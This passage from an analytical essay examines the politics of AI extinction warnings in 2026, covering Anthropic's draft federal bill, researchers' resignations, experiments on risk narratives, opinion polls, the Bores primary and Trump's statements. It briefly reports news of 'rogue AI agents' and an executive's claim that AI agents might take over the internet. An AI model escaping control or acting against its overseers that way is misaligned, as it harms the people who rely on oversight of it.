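Anthropic is harder to judge. It had published its own safety framework since 2023, so SB 53 required little that it wasn't already doing, but the law may be a heavy burden for a less careful competitor. This is the best evidence for regulatory capture in Anthropic's case, although the competitors who bear that burden are giants such as Meta, since the law's main duties don't apply to small firms. A company that sincerely thought its own precautions necessary would also want everyone else to adopt them, so Anthropic's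 position on SB 53 is consistent with either motive.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

A better test of this claim came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

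Anthropic's draft bill is hard to square with nearly all theories about the company. It would make the government go to court to stop a dangerous model. That protects competitors as well, so a company trying to shut them out would be unlikely to propose it. But the bill is also strange coming from a company whose chief executive had said a month earlier that AI agents might soon take over the internet. By the time anyone could prove to a judge that such a takeover was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it.

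Anthropic may have written what it thought a Republican Congress would pass. Less charitably, it may have wanted mild, uniform federal rules in place of stricter state ones, as most companies do. Both could be true. Either way, the draft is better evidence than Anthropic's essays of how much to trust the company on regulation, because it was confidential and not written for the public.

### Warnings from people who left

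Warnings that accuse AI companies of recklessness are unlikely to be advertising for them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such terms after Vox exposed them. A company that wanted its staff to frighten the public would not have threatened to take their shares for speaking, though the agreements covered all criticism and weren't aimed at talk of extinction.

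In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", the New Statesman (2026) reported. Coxon followed in September and insisted that his own warning was "not a marketing stunt". That denial is weak evidence, since someone taking part in a stunt would say the same. His criticism of two companies by name, and his call for restraint that would hurt them both, are more relevant. But Bode points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Start-up employees commonly wait a year before they own any of their shares, so he may have given up less than Kokotajlo was prepared to.

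Hubinger's statement fits the marketing theory better than the resignations do, because he stayed at Anthropic. Seymour describes it as officially sanctioned, and the company evidently didn't think it damaging enough to disown. But the companies neither wrote nor controlled the warnings made by resigning, so anyone who holds the marketing theory has to say that these helped the companies by chance.

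### What is left of the claim

AI companies did not invent concern about AI risk. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had it before they had anything to sell, but the companies have since used it to recruit staff, raise money and explain why they should be the ones to build the technology. Coxon and Huang both have a point about the companies, because employees can be right that the danger is real while their employers ask for exemptions they shouldn't get.

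The request about competition law most needs watching. If the leading companies agree among themselves how fast to go, outsiders can't easily tell whether the agreement is a safety measure or a cartel. A legislator who thinks the danger is real but distrusts the companies could have a public agency set the limit, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, so that the companies don't need a private agreement. The companies would then lobby the agency, which is how regulatory capture usually happens, but Congress could question the agency and a rival could challenge its decisions in court.

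## Whether origin stories change opinion, votes or laws

People on every side of the AI debate pay to spread accounts of where AI risk concern came from, so they evidently expect those accounts to change minds. They could be wrong, since campaigns often pay for messages that have no effect.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The ethics critics' displacement account includes the claim that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

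The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, on either AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

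The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could be chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they tested. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

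One result suggests the opposite. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In June the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points. The reported p-value implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. The difference may come from the design, because participants rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June.

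The experiments are good evidence against the psychological claim, at least for people who read a few headlines and answer straight away. They can't show what years of such headlines do, and they don't test the critics' stronger claim, which is about institutions. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so it can't take up two concerns at once as easily as a voter can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also distinguishes the psychological claim from the institutional one, and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

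The effects of origin stories on opinion, votes and laws are hard to isolate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction drew hype and investment to AI, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

### Changing the messenger

Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the messenger, so they didn't test whether it matters who gives a warning. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the effect of the source by giving students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either J. Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of opinions had moved towards the article when students trusted the source, and about 7% when they didn't. Four weeks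 later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than its source. An attack on a messenger may therefore wear off unless someone keeps repeating it.

Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2003 that students judged a welfare plan mainly by which party they believed supported it, even when the plan contradicted their own ideology. The students said they had judged it on its merits. "Effective altruist" could work like a party label for people who think of the movement as left-wing, though most voters probably haven't heard enough about it to make that association.

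A 2018 study by Ralph Barnes and colleagues comes closest to testing the kind of accusations made against AI companies. They showed 439 students and 199 other adults a series of scientific claims, each with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist weakened belief in the claims about as much as attacks on the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest could be as damaging as an allegation of fraud. If the same holds for AI, opponents of regulation would persuade more people by pointing to financial stakes in Anthropic than by bringing up concern for shrimp welfare.

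A source can gain credibility by speaking against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts. Warnings from people who build AI may benefit in the same way, which would explain why critics try so hard to show that the warnings serve the companies' interests.

None of these experiments used a subject on which people heard from both sides every day. Real audiences hear the attack and the reply, and many already have an opinion of the people involved.

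### The polls of 2026

Nolan and Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the Trump administration began its online campaign, but the poll they cited was taken too early to support this. In that Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Public First conducted it online with 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The main attacks began on the 14th, so some respondents answered before them and few of the others can have heard much of the campaign.

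The 63% also combines quite different opinions. It includes 17% who thought destruction "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates the result, because someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily terrified.

Earlier polls worded their questions differently. More than three years before the campaign, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a similar figure. Just over three months before the campaign, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that only 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, reported the highest figure of all, but it asked about concern.

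| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% believed it could |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
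| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Differences in wording could account for all of the apparently dramatic rise down the last three rows. For example, Evan Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10%, could truthfully say that he is very concerned and sees a significant risk, but also that extinction isn't likely.

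Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. The question wasn't about extinction, but the result suggests that neither the warnings nor the campaign against them greatly changed opinion about AI in general.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Partisan cues like those in Cohen's experiments might explain this divergence. But a few weeks of posts about effective altruism can't explain most of a change that happened over three years.

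Even a clear rise in fear during September wouldn't show that the campaign had failed. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and news of rogue AI agents all came within days of the campaign. Suppose those events alone would have raised the share of worried people from 55% to 65%, but the campaign limited the rise to 61%. Pollsters would record a six-point increase even though the campaign had reduced worry by four points. The campaign may also have aimed to keep Republican members of Congress united, which a national poll can't measure.

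#### Distrust without reassurance

Politico's pollsters also asked directly about an origin story, and about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. So by mid-September a sizeable minority accepted the marketing account, but most people did not.

People who distrust AI companies are often still worried about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% held both opinions. For them, evidence that executives are self-interested may be a reason to want regulation rather than to worry less.

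The same poll found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support is weaker when slowing down might mean falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to Politico's survey were split on whether that was acceptable. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that warnings about China are a more persuasive argument against regulation than links to effective altruism.

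By October the administration was clearly losing the public argument, whatever effect the campaign had. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But beliefs about AI seldom decide votes. In Jain's June poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and nearly everyone who expected extinction left AI off their list.

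### Alex Bores and the money

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. According to Fortune (2026), his Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 was the first race that both AI camps fought over.

Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC network, spent $8.15 million against Assemblyman Alex Bores, and groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million for him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* puts the AI groups' total lower, at roughly $20 million. Bores lost the primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg came third with 11%, according to City & State (2026).

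The advertisements were mainly about subjects other than who first worried about AI. One from Leading the Future's network attacked Bores for working at Palantir, whose software helps immigration officers deport people. Bores had left the company in 2019 and said he did so because of this work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Investors who disliked an AI law were paying for advertisements about deportations aimed at Manhattan Democrats, presumably because they expected that issue to lose Bores more votes than the law would.

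His rivals also used his industry ties against him. Particle.news' *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary* reports that in a televised debate they pressed him about his backers and argued that his AI proposals would favour technology firms. This was the regulatory capture story, and Anthropic-linked spending made it easier to tell. Voters heard it while much of the technology industry was spending millions to beat him.

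Bores's loss is weak evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that came to about $18 million, close to what Bores's supporters spent. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so a voter who wanted AI regulation could choose either man.

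The attacks may even have helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he became nationally known as Leading the Future's top target, and attention is valuable to a state assemblyman in a crowded primary. One election isn't enough to tell whether the attacks helped or hurt him overall.

Other politicians may have been a more important audience than Manhattan's voters. Newsday (2026) reports Bores's warning that the spending would deter state legislators and members of Congress from taking up the subject. Illinois still enacted its audit law the following month, and members of Congress continued to write AI bills. But a legislator who quietly drops an idea leaves no record, so it is unknown how many the spending deterred.

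### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

President Trump's statements about AI changed considerably in two months. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the national intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported that month. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

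He changed what he said about the danger more than what he said about regulation. He has set up a task force on superintelligence, so he no longer seems to think the whole subject is a hoax. But accepting some guardrails while rejecting "robust" regulation is consistent, and it is close to his claim in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The timing of Trump's softer tone on AI danger fits several explanations. Polls were bad for him before the midterm elections on 3 November, and Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported another on 7 October. He was also negotiating with China. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September, and after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". More incidents had also come to light. He could have softened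 his tone for any of these reasons without changing his mind about effective altruists, and officials could go on attacking the movement while he did so.

### Did any bill change?

The best-documented changes to AI bills have explanations other than origin stories. In August 2024 Scott Wiener dropped a planned state agency from California's SB 1047 and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes like these and based its case on what the clauses would do. The complaint about Dan Hendrycks's stake in an auditing company resulted in his giving up the stake, not in a change to the bill.

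After passing the RAISE Act, New York's legislators weakened it in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December 2025. The deal brought the act closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the stricter version, and Hochul wanted the two states to have a common standard. Both the lobbying and Hochul's position can be explained without reference to effective altruism.

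The effect of origin stories on who sponsors a bill is harder to judge than their effect on its text. Celeste Maloy put her name to the SAFE AI Act in November, two months after the White House began treating effective altruists as an enemy, so the effective altruist label did not deter every Republican. But she was the only Republican backer, and the label may have deterred others. Members of Congress rarely explain why they didn't sponsor a bill. The best evidence that an attack had an effect would be a draft that changed soon afterward, along with emails or testimony from the staff who changed it.

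### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could test the effect of origin stories more directly by giving all participants the same bill and evidence and changing only the account of where the concern came from. One group would read that by 1960 Turing and Wiener had written about machines escaping human control. Another would read that effective altruist donors paid for much of the research. A third would read that AI companies have used the danger to recruit staff and raise money, and a fourth would read a neutral passage of the same length. All three accounts are true, so the researchers would not need to deceive participants.

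The evidence should also vary, with half of each group reading about a test that an independent laboratory had repeated and half reading one expert's estimate of the chance of extinction. This would separate reasonable caution from the genetic fallacy. If an origin story lowers confidence in the estimate but not in the repeated test, people are using it sensibly. If it lowers confidence in both equally, they are probably discounting evidence because of who is associated with it.

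Participants would then say how great they think the danger is and whether they support the bill, with half answering in the reverse order. The two answers might move in opposite directions, since someone who learns that companies profit from fear might think the danger smaller but want the companies regulated more. The researchers should also ask again a month later, because the effect of a distrusted source faded within four weeks in Hovland and Weiss's study.

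A sample of about 6,300 people could detect a five-point difference in support for the bill between any two accounts, assuming about half support it and the researchers want an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The same sample could detect a ten-point difference in an account's effect between the two kinds of evidence. Detecting a five-point difference there would take about 25,000 people, which would be expensive but would cost far less than the primary in Manhattan.

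A survey of voters still wouldn't show what legislators do. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. Researchers could send their offices a real offer of a briefing on AI, keeping the description of the bill the same but varying which accurate account they give of where concern about AI risk came from, and then count how many offices accept each version. Many offices would ignore the message, so researchers could detect only large effects, but accepting would commit an office to spending time on a briefing, which answering a survey doesn't.
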